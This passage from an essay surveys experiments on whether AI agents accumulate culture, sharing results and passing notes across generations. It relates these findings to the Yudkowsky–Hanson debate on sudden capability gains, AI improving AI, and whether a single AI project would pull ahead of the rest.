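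If such a model failed to discover relativity, the reason might be that it didn't understand the physics of 1904. A success would also be hard to trust, because a few misdated books or later editors' notes could reveal the answer. So the experiment that would best separate a learner's own ability from its culture remains to be done.

### Do groups of AI agents build up knowledge?

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents can build a culture of their own, using small networks that had learned nothing from human text. In one task, an agent had to work out a hidden sequence of digits by guessing. In another, it had to visit goals on a grid in the right order while seeing only the squares in front of it. Each new agent could watch the best performer of the previous generation, but less and less often, so that it had to finish alone. It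 was not rewarded for copying as such.

The chains of agents did better than a single agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, when every generation started with a fresh random network, agents that could watch just one earlier generation beat an agent trained without interruption for the length of five generations. This seems to be because a lone learner settles early on a mediocre approach and stays there, whereas a newcomer can copy what works without inheriting the habits. Pope treats a learner's death mainly as a waste, but replacing the learner helped here.

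When Cook and colleagues trained agents on the digit task alongside demonstrators that were almost always right, the agents came to rely on them and accumulated less afterwards. The tasks were tiny, and the researchers chose the best performer for each generation to watch, whereas Henrich's model assumes people make that choice themselves.

Experiments on cultural evolution among language models have given mixed results. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises work by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game where one player can give something up to benefit another. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Under this procedure, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5.

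AI agents can pass on things that the receivers could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents running on strong models made up new languages, and some weaker models learned languages they were unable to construct. Chimpanzees and bumblebees have done something similar, but people had to supply the invention. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited lifespans could leave written documents in a simulated world, and later agents built on earlier documents in branching lines of descent. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents no memory except a shared store of text that gradually decayed, and the agents developed ways of maintaining it. However, all these agents had already absorbed a vast amount of human culture, including descriptions of how societies keep records, so they were hardly starting a culture from scratch.

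In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharing helps within one generation. Five copies of a model each tried to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test only eight points per function, but together they could get 40 by pooling their results. The researchers mentioned a message board but did not tell the agents to use it. A perfect score was 1, and always predicting zero would have scored 0.5.

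Google's Argon 4 gained most, going from 0.629 without the message board to 0.943 with it. Two OpenAI models gained about 0.1 each. The other ten models gained little or nothing, and three of Anthropic's never posted. The models that did well alone tended to post more, which suggests that individual ability and sharing reinforce each other, much as Pinker thinks they did in human evolution.

Chains of agents that leave each other notes still tend to stop improving. In the text games that Liu used, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30% of the hidden rules correctly after the first life and about 50% after the fifth, then improved no further. A correct statement was carried into the next note 89% of the time, and a missing one appeared in the next note 14% of the time. These two rates come close to predicting the plateau. If s is the chance that a correct statement is carried over, gains and losses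 balance when the share of correct rules is 0.14/(0.14 + 1 − s), ignoring false statements. The table keeps the 14% fixed and varies s.

| Chance that a correct rule survives each handover | Share of rules correct once the notes level off |
|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 89% (measured) | 56% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% |

With perfect copying, even slow discovery would eventually find every rule.

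### Copying a skill exactly

A developer can copy a trained model's parameters to a thousand machines without loss, which people have never been able to do with their knowledge. Yudkowsky had such copying in mind when he suggested that people had only just crossed the threshold of sharing knowledge. If he is right, machines could still gain much more from sharing knowledge, beyond the one-time gain that separated us from chimpanzees.

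Exact copying is also a lossless form of the sharing that Hanson stressed. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how widely the copies would spread. A company that keeps them to itself gains something like its own civilisation, but if rivals can obtain the copies or reproduce the methods behind them, everyone's models improve.

Exact copying still does less than Yudkowsky imagined. Copying an entire model is easy, but nobody can reliably transfer a single skill from one model to another. Copies of the same model also start with the same knowledge, so in the message-board experiment they had new information to share only because each had tested different points.

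Copies of an AI model don't share what they work out during a session through their parameters, so they rely on notes. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes how Anthropic tested a model on a 1946 geometry problem about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Separate copies worked on the problem, then one summarised the approaches and passed the summary to further copies. This is more like scientists writing to one another than like downloading a skill.

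### Sudden gains, but no single winner so far

Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden gains has held up fairly well within particular fields. The gains in Go took about two years, and AI went from school mathematics to famous open problems within a few years. He has since written that the outcome was further toward his side of the debate than his own 2008 position, because such simple designs became so general. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. The transformer seems to be one.

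The feedback loop in which AI improves AI has been less dramatic than predicted. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks. AI has begun to speed up AI research, which is more than the little progress Yudkowsky expected below his threshold, but nothing like an intelligence explosion has followed. That could still change, since the loop started only recently. Yudkowsky has said that quick gains without self-improvement make it more plausible that AI could spend some time above the human level without becoming superintelligent.

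Hanson's doubt that one project would leave the rest behind has held up better. Within about two years of AlphaGo Zero, Facebook and a volunteer project called Leela Zero had used its published method to build their own superhuman programs. After OpenAI disproved the conjecture about points one unit apart, Anthropic's model solved it too, often by a different route. The two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time. Simultaneous discovery is common in human science when several people start from the same literature, and these companies share most of their literature, train with similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers.

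However, the leaders are a handful of very rich companies, far fewer than the many firms Hanson pictured exchanging small improvements. Both refutations came from internal models that outsiders could not use, so one company could have a larger lead than its published results suggest.
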